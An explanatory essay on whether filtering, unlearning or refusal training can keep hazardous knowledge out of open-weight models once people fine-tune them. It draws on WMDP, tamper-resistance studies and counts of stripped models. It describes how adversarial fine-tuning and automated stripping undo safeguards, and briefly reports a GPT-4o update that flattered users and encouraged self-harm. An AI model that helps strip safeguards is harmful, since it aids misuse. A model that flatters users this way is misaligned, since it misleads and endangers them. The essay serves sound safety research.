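# Whether removing hazardous knowledge from open-weight AI models can prevent misuse by people who can fine-tune them

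## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and the ways to remove knowledge

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters are public. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published such models. Researchers study how they work, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to someone else's server, and small teams adapt them to languages that the big companies neglect. But people who want help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid can download them too. One response is to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. Anyone who has the parameters can train the model again, so whether removal works depends on whether that training brings the knowledge back.

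Most of those parameters are *weights*. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction, usually about the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction a little better. Knowledge of a subject such as insulin ends up spread across the weights, so the file has no entry for insulin that a developer could look up and delete.

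Training comes in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage. *Fine-tuning* is further training, on a smaller set of data, of a model that has already been trained. A developer fine-tunes a raw model to turn it into a polite assistant, and a radiology department might fine-tune that assistant on its own scans. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in the same way as pretraining but costs far less. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so people would rather adapt a published model than build one. *Adversarial fine-tuning* is fine-tuning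 meant to undo a safeguard or restore an ability that the developer removed.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or code, so outsiders usually cannot check what a developer left out of the data.

Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. If that holds, an ability now available only through a company's servers will be in a downloadable model fairly soon.

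### What a developer gives up on release

A closed model runs on its developer's machines, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. This gives the developer controls that don't depend on the weights. Separate filters can screen what users type and what the model answers, and staff can monitor traffic for abuse, check who customers are, and ban accounts. If the model turns out to be harmful, the developer can also patch it or switch it off.

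A developer who publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of these safeguards. Some developers ship a filter with the model, which helps honest companies that build products on it, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. The developer can't see how that person uses the model and has no account to ban.

Developers also lose the ability to withdraw a model once they release its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.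 Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to many casual bad actors, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews an existing set of risk procedures for frontier models and marks each one that assumes the developer still controls the model. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. For models of medium risk, the older procedures relied on checking customers, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs. All three require users to reach the model through the developer. The new framework therefore relies more on measures that act before release or that stay with the weights after release.

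### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at everything except medicine, used here as a harmless stand-in for hazardous subjects. Medicine is the *forget domain*, the subject matter to be removed, and everything else is the *retain domain*, which should stay intact.

Drawing the line between the two takes some care. Rathi and Radford (2026) used this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, virology and the drug industry as medicine. They kept biochemistry and genetics without a medical use in the data, along with everyday mentions of body parts. They based the definition mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. That is convenient for measuring results, but a developer worried about a real danger has no guarantee that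 an exam covers it.

The developer now has three main options, which differ in when they act and what they change.

*Refusal training* comes after pretraining. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline medical questions. If a user asks which hormone treats an underactive thyroid, the model replies that it cannot help. The training changes only this response, and the answer the model learned during pretraining is still in its weights.

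*Unlearning* also comes after pretraining, but it goes for the knowledge. The developer alters the trained model so that it no longer shows what it knew about thyroids, even to someone who has tricked it out of refusing. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave a method that shows the usual shape of the thing. It trains the model to make one quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

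Both terms concern the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network while it reads a text. The first term shrinks as the activations on forget-domain texts move from their original values towards a new target. The second grows as the activations on ordinary texts move away from the original model's. The factor α sets how much damage to the rest of the model the developer accepts in exchange for more forgetting. The formula does not require the knowledge to be erased. The knowledge could remain in the model but be inaccessible in the usual ways, and researchers disagree about which happens.

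*Pretraining data filtering* comes first. Before training begins, the developer runs the data through a classifier and removes the medical material, either as whole documents or, in Rathi and Radford's version, as single *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model splits text into. The resulting model has never read about thyroid treatment. Casper and colleagues point out that the flaws in a badly built filter may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again from scratch. A developer who botches refusal training only has to redo the refusal training.

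A newer method, related to filtering, keeps the medical texts in the data but steers what the model learns from them into a small group of parameters, which the developer removes before release. One training run can then produce both a full model for trusted users and one without those parameters for everyone else.

These differences suggest how much work each method leaves to an attacker. With the refusing model, the attacker only has to train it to stop refusing. With the unlearned model, they have to restore knowledge that may still be partly there. The filtered model has to be taught medicine, which requires medical texts and more training. This reasoning is theoretical and has to be checked against experiments.

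### Tamper resistance and its units

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can only make undoing them take more work. *Tamper resistance* is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the model.

To measure it, an experimenter has to decide when the safeguard counts as undone. For removed knowledge, the test is usually *recovery*, the return of the ability to the level of a comparable model from which nothing was removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained an unfiltered twin of each filtered model to make this comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study of models that read protein sequences instead of prose. Training a twin is expensive, but without one nobody can tell how much of the safeguard is left. If fine-tuning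 raises the medicine-free model's score on a medical exam from 30% to 50%, the safeguard is almost gone if the twin scores 52%, but most of it remains if the twin scores 85%.

Papers measure the effort in different units. Some count training *steps*, each of which is one round of adjusting the weights. Others count the tokens processed during training, or the arithmetic in floating-point operations (an exaFLOP is a billion billion of them). The number of operations can be converted into hours on a rented chip, and so into dollars.

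How hard it seems to restore removed knowledge depends a good deal on the unit used to measure the effort. In an experiment by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, it took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to restore what filtering had removed from a language model. Maiwald and colleagues, who cite the experiment, estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars, which makes the attack seem much easier than the step count does. Steps are also hard to compare across papers. One step in the protein study processes more than eight times as many tokens as one step in O'Brien's, and the tokens themselves differ because each protein token is a single amino acid.

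A dollar figure is the easiest measure to grasp, but it covers only the computing. It applies only to an attacker who already has suitable training texts and knows how to train the model. Maiwald and colleagues note these limits in their own estimate, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers can't responsibly publish a test of how to build a weapon, so they use a *proxy benchmark*, a test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. For language models, most of the evidence is based on one such benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

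Li and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and about twenty universities and other organisations, spent over 200,000 dollars on the WMDP benchmark. Academics and technical consultants wrote its multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions go well beyond a school textbook but stop short of instructions. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Li and colleagues removed whatever their experts flagged as sensitive and had lawyers check the rest against American export controls.

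The first release of *The WMDP Benchmark* had 4,157 questions. Later work generally uses the conference version, which has 3,668: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security (*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, 2026). Experiments on removing knowledge tend to leave out chemistry. Li and colleagues left it out of their own experiments because they were unsure that unlearning it would be worth the harm to the model's general abilities.

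Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing would score 25% on average. On the biosecurity questions, a guesser would score within about 2.4 percentage points of that 95% of the time. On the first release, the open-weight model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% in biosecurity and 42.9% in cybersecurity before any unlearning. Its score could therefore fall much further in biosecurity than in cybersecurity before reaching the level of guessing.

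Removal methods aim to bring a model's score on the hazardous-knowledge test down to about 25%, which is what random guessing would get. The simplest explanation for such a score is that the knowledge is gone, but there are two others. The model may still hold the knowledge in a form that its answers don't reveal, a possibility Li and colleagues raise themselves. Or the method may have damaged the model so badly that it answers everything at random. To check for such damage, experimenters also report the model's score on a general exam, most often MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They look for a model that fails the hazardous-knowledge test but still passes the general one.

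According to the WMDP paper, a model that scores badly on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. To check the benchmark as a proxy, the researchers tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, but it is more doubtful that would-be attackers are held back by a lack of the knowledge that multiple-choice questions test.

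### Who might do the fine-tuning

Fifty dollars and a weekend of work stop some people and not others. Tse and colleagues distinguish at least four kinds of actor:

- *Ordinary users* do not touch the weights. They run the model with existing software and try whatever tricks others have published.
- *Skilled developers* have a single machine with suitable chips and can use publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
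- *Professional teams* have the engineers to retrain a whole model and to build larger systems around it.
- *Well-resourced actors* have expertise, money, computing power and private data on a par with a company that develops models.

A removal method could in principle succeed against ordinary users and fail against everyone else. Model size affects who falls into each group, because the largest models need substantial hardware and expertise even to run. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

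However, one group can use another's work. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. Tse and colleagues think this interaction matters more than any single group does. It already happens on a large scale with refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. If people are willing to share a model, then, someone may need to recover its removed knowledge only once.

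*Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. It probably varies across the four groups, since a novice has more to learn from a model than a team with its own specialists, but may be less able to act on what it provides. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. If a stripped model with the same abilities is already in circulation, filtering the next release changes little, however well the filter holds. Bengio and colleagues warn that when each release is compared only with the model before it, a series of small, acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

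## The case for removing hazardous knowledge before release

Several groups of researchers think that developers should take hazardous knowledge out of open-weight models before publishing them or, better still, never put it in. None of them expects this to stop every misuser. Put together from their papers, the argument has four premises:

1. Once a developer has released a model, the only safeguards that stay with every copy are those inside the weights.
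2. An attacker can switch a suppressed ability back on, but has to teach the model an ability it never learned.
3. Teaching takes money, data and skill, and each increase in what it takes makes some would-be misusers give up.
4. A safeguard that stops some misusers reduces harm, even if others get past it.

So a developer should remove hazardous knowledge before publishing a model's weights, and the second premise favours doing this by filtering the training data. Few of the researchers defend the whole argument. The WMDP paper, which did much to establish unlearning as a safety proposal, was mainly about models whose weights are not published.

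### A last line of defence

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) made an early version of the case in *Self-Destructing Models*. They divided existing protections into structural ones, such as licences, export controls and the vetting of users, and technical ones, which change the model. Most structural protections work by keeping the parameters away from bad actors. The 2023 version of the paper cited Llama, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved applicants. Someone leaked it, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. They concluded that developers should assume a model's parameters will eventually get out and should make them as harmless as they can, as a "last line of defense".

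Proponents of removal also had a political reason for it. If people keep using open models to cause harm, regulators may turn to their existing tools, which mostly restrict access. Safeguards that survive release would give regulators another option. People who mainly want to keep models open therefore also have a reason to support removing hazardous knowledge.

### Switched off or never learned

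The second premise rests on the view that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) starts from this finding, which Jain and colleagues reported in 2023. More fine-tuning can then quickly restore a hidden ability. Refusal training and most unlearning methods are kinds of fine-tuning, so on this view they leave hazardous abilities in the model that an attacker could recover.

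O'Brien and colleagues guessed that a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be much harder to fine-tune for misuse. Their models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training. Tse and colleagues write that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is true almost by definition, but it leaves open how hard it would be to teach the model that capability.

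Li and colleagues had claimed much less for unlearning when they proposed it in the WMDP paper, where they were thinking mainly of closed models. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model through a programming interface and one of them adds dangerous knowledge, the company can run unlearning afterward, before the model answers any questions. The company therefore makes the last change to the weights, and a user who later *jailbreaks* the model (tricks it out of refusing) should find nothing dangerous to extract.

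Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model after its developer has removed hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an unlearned model, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They wrote that their method "does not prevent relearning" in open models and left the problem to others.

They also doubted filtering, because users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and claim only that filtering makes this take much more work. The stronger claim for open-weight models therefore dates from 2025 and is about filtering, though O'Brien and colleagues called their safeguards "useful – but not unbreakable".

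### Raising the cost

Henderson and colleagues aimed to increase the "compute, data, and talent" that a harmful use requires, and they defined what success would look like. A published model is valuable to an attacker because it gives them a head start over training a model from nothing. With a fixed number of training examples, the head start is

E = max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θ_r, D))

Here θ is the published parameters, θ_r is random parameters, D is the attacker's training examples, f is a fine-tuning method, and M is the resulting score on the harmful task. Each maximum covers all the fine-tuning methods the attacker has the resources to try. If the published model can reach 80% and a random one 30%, the head start is 50 percentage points. With enough examples, even a random model may eventually learn the task, so in that case Henderson and colleagues measure the head start as the computing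 power the attacker saves.

An ideal defence removes the head start that released weights give an attacker, so that fine-tuning them is no easier than training a model from scratch. No defence inside the weights can make the attacker's work harder than that, because they can always discard the weights. Henderson and colleagues came close to this ideal in a small test with a harmless stand-in for a harmful task. They trained a very small language model to resist learning to identify people's gender from their biographies. After fine-tuning, it identified gender about as badly as a random model, but it could still identify people's professions.

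Filtering the training data removes only part of the head start that an open-weight model gives someone who fine-tunes it. A model trained without medical texts lacks what those texts would have taught it, but it still reads English and knows ordinary chemistry, so anyone who wants to teach it medicine starts well ahead of someone training a model from scratch.

In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) offer a simple model that helps explain why even a partial increase in cost should reduce harm. They imagine small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack, each expecting a different net benefit from trying. The benefits come from motives unrelated to fine-tuning, so only the costs change. When fine-tuning gets cheaper, the expected net benefit rises for every group, and some that had fallen just short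 of finding an attack worthwhile now do. Chan and colleagues focus on falling costs, but by the same reasoning, raising costs should deter some groups, and they list making fine-tuning harder and unlearning among the possible remedies.

Their model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how many groups are close to the line. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps states that monitor or deter attackers, though Chan and colleagues think attackers gain more on balance. Removal raises costs only in the hazardous subject, so most legitimate users should barely notice it. The exception is people who need that subject for defence. Li and colleagues warn that removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

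Of the three costs, O'Brien and colleagues put the most weight on data. They concede that computing power is a weak barrier, since someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more for very little money. Good training texts may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the cost of making WMDP that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This estimate is rough at best, because the money spent on WMDP paid for exam questions, while an attacker needs training texts.

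### Several imperfect layers

Safety engineers often compare a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. O'Brien and colleagues apply this idea to open-weight models. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt or that a search tool finds. *Circuit breaking*, a kind of training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text, protects against this. Fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking fairly easily, but filtering resists fine-tuning much better.

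How much a second defence adds depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Suppose two defences each stop nine attackers in ten. If their failures are unrelated, about one attacker in a hundred gets past both. If the same trick defeats both, one in ten does, and the second defence adds nothing. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining defences worked better than either alone against several attacks, but no model they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the hazardous information.

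Other safeguards lie outside the model. Li and colleagues described unlearning as one part of a larger solution and suggested that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen all their orders. Screening works the same way whichever model a customer has used, including a fine-tuned one.

Supporters of refusal training argue separately that it is useful even if fine-tuning can remove it, because many people never fine-tune a model. Henderson and colleagues call such safety training an essential part of any release, open or closed, while accepting that clever prompts and fine-tuning can both get around it. Tse and colleagues similarly think that the removable filters some developers ship with their models still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated actors.

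This is a reasonable argument for including refusal training but a poor one for relying on it, because ordinary users can still try published jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks are of little use against a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge.

### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. A developer can argue that its safeguards will stop people from using a dangerous ability, or that the model doesn't have the ability. The second argument is attractive because it doesn't require the developer to foresee every way around the safeguards. It is also hard to prove, since a model that fails a test may still contain the knowledge being tested.

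If experimenters tamper with a model by fine-tuning it, disturbing its activations and attacking it with prompts, and a hazardous ability still doesn't appear, they have some reason to think the model lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues cite half a dozen papers that make similar arguments, and they present their own work as a step towards safety cases based on inability.

However, they say this about closed models. Outsiders can't freely retrain a closed model, so its developer mainly has to show that the model lacks the ability now. The developer of an open-weight model also has to show that nobody of concern has the resources to teach it that ability. Both arguments depend on how strong the attacks used to test the model were. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests set a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, and that other attacks would probably draw out worse behavior.

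### How two 2026 documents rank the defences

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe careful filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" in the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They rate unlearning lower, noting that attempts to make it resist tampering have "broadly struggled", but they want more research on it. They also made society's resilience to AI misuse a main research area for the first time, because they don't think prevention alone is reliable once a model's weights are public.

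Tse and colleagues reach much the same ranking in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI. They call curating training data the "leading candidate" among measures taken before a model exists and one of the strongest layers of protection available for an open release. They consider tamper-resistant training promising but hard to make robust. They also warn that curation is not a complete defence, because it can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later.

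The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Stephen Casper co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and commented on the framework, and two people from Concordia AI worked on both documents. The documents also draw on much of the same research. Tse and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that filtering is durable, but one of them, by Maini and colleagues, removed toxic and otherwise harmful text instead of specialist knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from that study, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune than the unfiltered ones.

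### What the case depends on

Nobody seriously disputes that outside safeguards fall away on release. The rest of the argument needs several further things to be true.

Removal works only if the hazardous knowledge can be separated from the rest and the model can't infer it from what remains. O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim to precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and don't extend it to tendencies such as producing toxic text. Casper and colleagues note that language models can be surprisingly good at inferring facts from pieces scattered across their training data. No current theory predicts which abilities a model will develop from filtered data.

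For removal to work, supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt must also be a poor substitute for a model that has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without the knowledge may also be worse at searching for it, just as human novices search a field less well than experts do. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

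For removal to prevent misuse, teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again has to stay expensive for the people who might misuse it. Casper and colleagues doubt that this is guaranteed, given how cheap the computing is. Also, once one person publishes a retrained model, everyone else can get it at almost no cost.

Finally, other developers have to filter too, or attackers can use an equally capable model that still has the knowledge. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues propose that developers share their filters, which are easy to pass on, and argue that no developer gains from having weapons protocols in its training data.

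## The case that fine-tuning makes removal unreliable

Critics of removal argue that people who might misuse an open-weight model have an advantage over its developer. The developer chooses the safeguards once, before release. After that, anyone with a copy can try any change to the weights, as often as they like. A new attack discovered five years later will still work on the old weights.

Three further arguments support the view that removal is unreliable. One skilled group can undo a safeguard for everyone else. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can usually fine-tune it more. Tests also can't cover attacks that no one has invented yet.

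### A decision that developers can't take back

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional", because a developer can publish a closed model at any time but can't close a published one. Holding a model back unnecessarily is therefore a less serious mistake than publishing a dangerous one, since it only delays release by some months. Closed models have flaws too, but their developers can fix them for every user at once. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw won't.

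How much this unreliability matters depends on how quickly society can adapt. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), accepts that anyone can retrain a published model to misbehave, but he opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He expects the first serious incidents to push governments into acting long before attacks become catastrophic. He also gives the best objection to this view, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A government that acts after an incident can stop later releases but can't recall the copies people already have.

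Biology may be the hardest case. In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open weights, Dario Amodei, the AI company's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon quickly, while building a defence would take years even if all went well. A dangerous model would stay in circulation throughout that time.

### Stripped models in circulation

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, found that people stripped the refusal training from 3,471 models and published them on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. People also made 8,164 compressed copies, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the accounts that stripped models also made compressed copies. After someone automated the stripping in late 2025, the number of newly stripped models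 rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Removing the original does little to limit access because the copies sit under different accounts and on different sites. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a hosting site that wanted to slow their spread could start with those accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, which had moderated lightly until then. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier count, found 11,598 such models on the site, of which Hugging Face had flagged about 17%. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, although a few very popular ones raise the average.

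These counts are about refusals, and restoring hazardous knowledge to a filtered model would be harder. But how hard this is for the average attacker matters less than how hard it is for the most capable group willing to share its work.

One reply, which Tse and colleagues also make, is that the most dangerous models will be too big for most people to run or fine-tune. The survey is consistent with this, since 41% of its entries have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or a home graphics card. The evidence of mass redistribution so far therefore comes largely from small models and is a weaker guide to what would happen with the largest.

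Another reply is that small inconveniences still put people off. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built around stripped models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications began climbing faster in mid-2025, when such models became easier to install, rather than in November, when their supply surged. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that even people who want a stripped model tend to choose the one that takes the least effort. It is weak evidence of how a determined group would behave, and such groups are the most likely to attempt something catastrophic.

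### The cost of carrying on

The argument from small extra cost is easiest to see if an attacker's spending is split in two:

C = F + c · n

Here F is the cost of preparation, which includes chips, working software, the skill to use them and suitable training texts. The cost of one training step is c, and n is the number of steps it takes to undo the safeguard. Researchers who study tamper resistance usually report n. But if F makes up most of the total cost, raising n changes the total little. Suppose preparation costs 20 times as much as running 10,000 steps. A defence that raises n from 100 to 10,000 then makes training a hundred times more expensive, but adds only about 5% to the attacker's total cost.

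O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power is a weak barrier and that even the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in their own result are not very many in absolute terms.

The cost of undoing a safeguard is also falling. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay by a research fellow whom Aaron Maiwald mentored, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that chips deliver about 1.4 times more computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3. At those rates, training becomes about 4.2 times cheaper every year. For a safeguard to still cost 10,000 dollars to undo in three years, it would have to cost about 27,000 dollars to undo today if only chips improve, and about 700,000 dollars if both trends continue. The essay estimates that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' model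 costs about 200 dollars, which is more than Maiwald and colleagues' estimate but far below either of those amounts.

Even a perfect safeguard, one that left an attacker no better off than starting from scratch, would weaken as training got cheaper. At the faster rate, the cost of training Evo 2, a model that reads DNA, would drop from about $10 million to under $100,000 within four years. At the slower rate, that would take more than a decade. The skill included in F may also become easier to obtain, since AI systems can increasingly do the engineering for people who can't.

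The faster projection is weakly supported because its estimate for algorithms comes from training new models, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning attacks get cheaper at the same pace. The essay warns against extrapolating that estimate too neatly. It also treats the question of whether larger models are harder to restore as decisive, though that question had no published answer at the time. Maiwald and colleagues have since found that larger models are harder to restore, at least among protein models, and think the cost could become a serious obstacle in much larger ones. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, still cost less than 80 dollars to restore, but the largest language models have trillions of parameters.

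A better reply is that filtering forces an attacker to find the right training data, which may be scarce, as well as to run more steps. Some other safeguards fail even when the attacker has no hazardous texts. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge. The argument from small extra cost therefore works against claims that rest on counting training steps, but it doesn't answer the claim that the data is hard to get.

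### Tests as lower bounds

Experimenters can only report on the attacks they tried. Let A be all the modifications an attacker could make to a model, T the ones that experimenters tested, and R(a) the model's score on hazardous questions after modification a. Then

max R(a) over T ≤ max R(a) over A

The best score in the tests is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A well-informed attacker would need to pay no more than the cost of the cheapest successful attack in a study, and someone may find a cheaper one.

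Defences tend to look weaker when outside teams test them. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose defences applied after pretraining often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other teams test such defences, the best withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps. The different units may explain part of this gap, since one step usually covers several examples. But Casper and colleagues also say that safeguards which resist some kinds of tampering fail against others, and that results depend heavily on how experimenters set up the attack.

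Most tests use fine-tuning alone. Compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safety training, but researchers have not yet systematically tested these methods against defences built to resist tampering. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of fine-tuning and consider it plausible that attacks needing fewer resources exist.

Tests of removal can also be too narrow. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a removed ability by combining harmless facts it kept. A test of the removed facts could miss this.

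No security test can cover every possible attack, and people still rely on tested products such as locks. Trying every attack is impractical for researchers, and it would be for a single attacker too. But many attackers can divide the search over many years, and they need only one success. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants an upper limit on what it could do in anyone's hands. Testing gives only a lower bound, and more testing raises that bound toward the limit without showing how far away the limit still is.

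### Useless, or just unreliable

These arguments could support the strong conclusion that removing knowledge from open-weight models is useless, or the weaker one that removal may help but no decision to release a model should depend on it.

Hardly anyone who has studied the matter closely defends the strong claim without conditions. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) comes close, stating that guardrails added by fine-tuning offer "little to no defense" in open models. However, it is about training a model to behave well and does not discuss filtering. It also opposes government regulation of open models today. The essay on falling costs goes further, covering filtering and finding that no current safeguard is a meaningful barrier. But it accepts that safeguards could buy time for other defences, and it would be more optimistic if the cost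 of undoing them rose steeply with model size.

The weaker claim has much broader support, including from people who favour removal. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard". Barez and colleagues say much the same about unlearning, and three of them also worked on O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study. The American developer Thinking Machines published two open-weight models in 2026 and explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It doesn't count refusals as a durable safeguard, and it regards the removal of specialised knowledge as a promising but unsettled research question.

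The evidence favours the weaker claim, that removal is unreliable, over the claim that it is useless. Anyone who restores the knowledge can share the resulting model, so a single success can be enough to enable misuse, and testing can't rule one out. But removal would be useless only if the extra work deterred nobody, which is hard to believe when people prefer whichever stripped model is easiest to install.

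### Controlling access instead

If developers can't rely on safeguards inside the weights when deciding whether to release a model, the alternative is to control who gets the weights. Few people in this debate ask for a general ban on open weights. Anthropic says it has never advocated one, and calls instead for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Tse and colleagues recommend choosing among several release channels, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users. Their example is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

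Staging a release gives developers time to find problems, but the last stage is as irreversible as any other release. Approved downloads have a similar weakness, as Meta found when someone leaked Llama. Thinking Machines proposes an intermediate stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers with their own data. The company keeps the weights, monitors how people use them and can withdraw access. It says that this preserves most of the benefits of openness, and that the final stage should not follow automatically. Casper and colleagues discuss a more technical compromise, in which users run part of a model and the developer keeps the rest. They warn that nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

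Access control has its own critics. In July 2026 more than 200 companies signed an open letter defending open weights, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026). The signatories argue that outsiders can break into closed models or misuse them, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Companies that sell closed models would also profit from limits on open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say safety rules could end up protecting the largest firms from competition.

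Access control depends on other developers as much as filtering does. That same month, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling the most sensitive training data as well. Unlike controlling weights, this hinders people who want to retrain models that are already public. It can't do much about data that is already public, which includes most of the relevant data on proteins.

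## The case for judging a release by what the fine-tuned model can do

A third group of researchers and developers assumes that someone will strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, and asks how dangerous the model is without them. Before release, the developer fine-tunes its own model to be as harmful as possible, as an attacker would, and tests the result. It publishes the original weights only if the altered model is still too weak to do serious harm, or adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

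Those are two different conditions. Let W be the worst case, meaning the highest score on a test of dangerous ability that the developer can get out of the model by altering it. Then

absolute test: W < H

marginal test: W − B < d

H is the score at which the developer considers the ability dangerous, B is the score of the best model already available, and d is the largest increase over B that the developer will accept. Suppose H is 70. A model with a worst-case score of 60 passes the absolute test, but if B is 40, it is much more capable than any model already available. A model with a worst-case score of 82 fails the absolute test, but if B is 80, withholding it protects hardly anyone.

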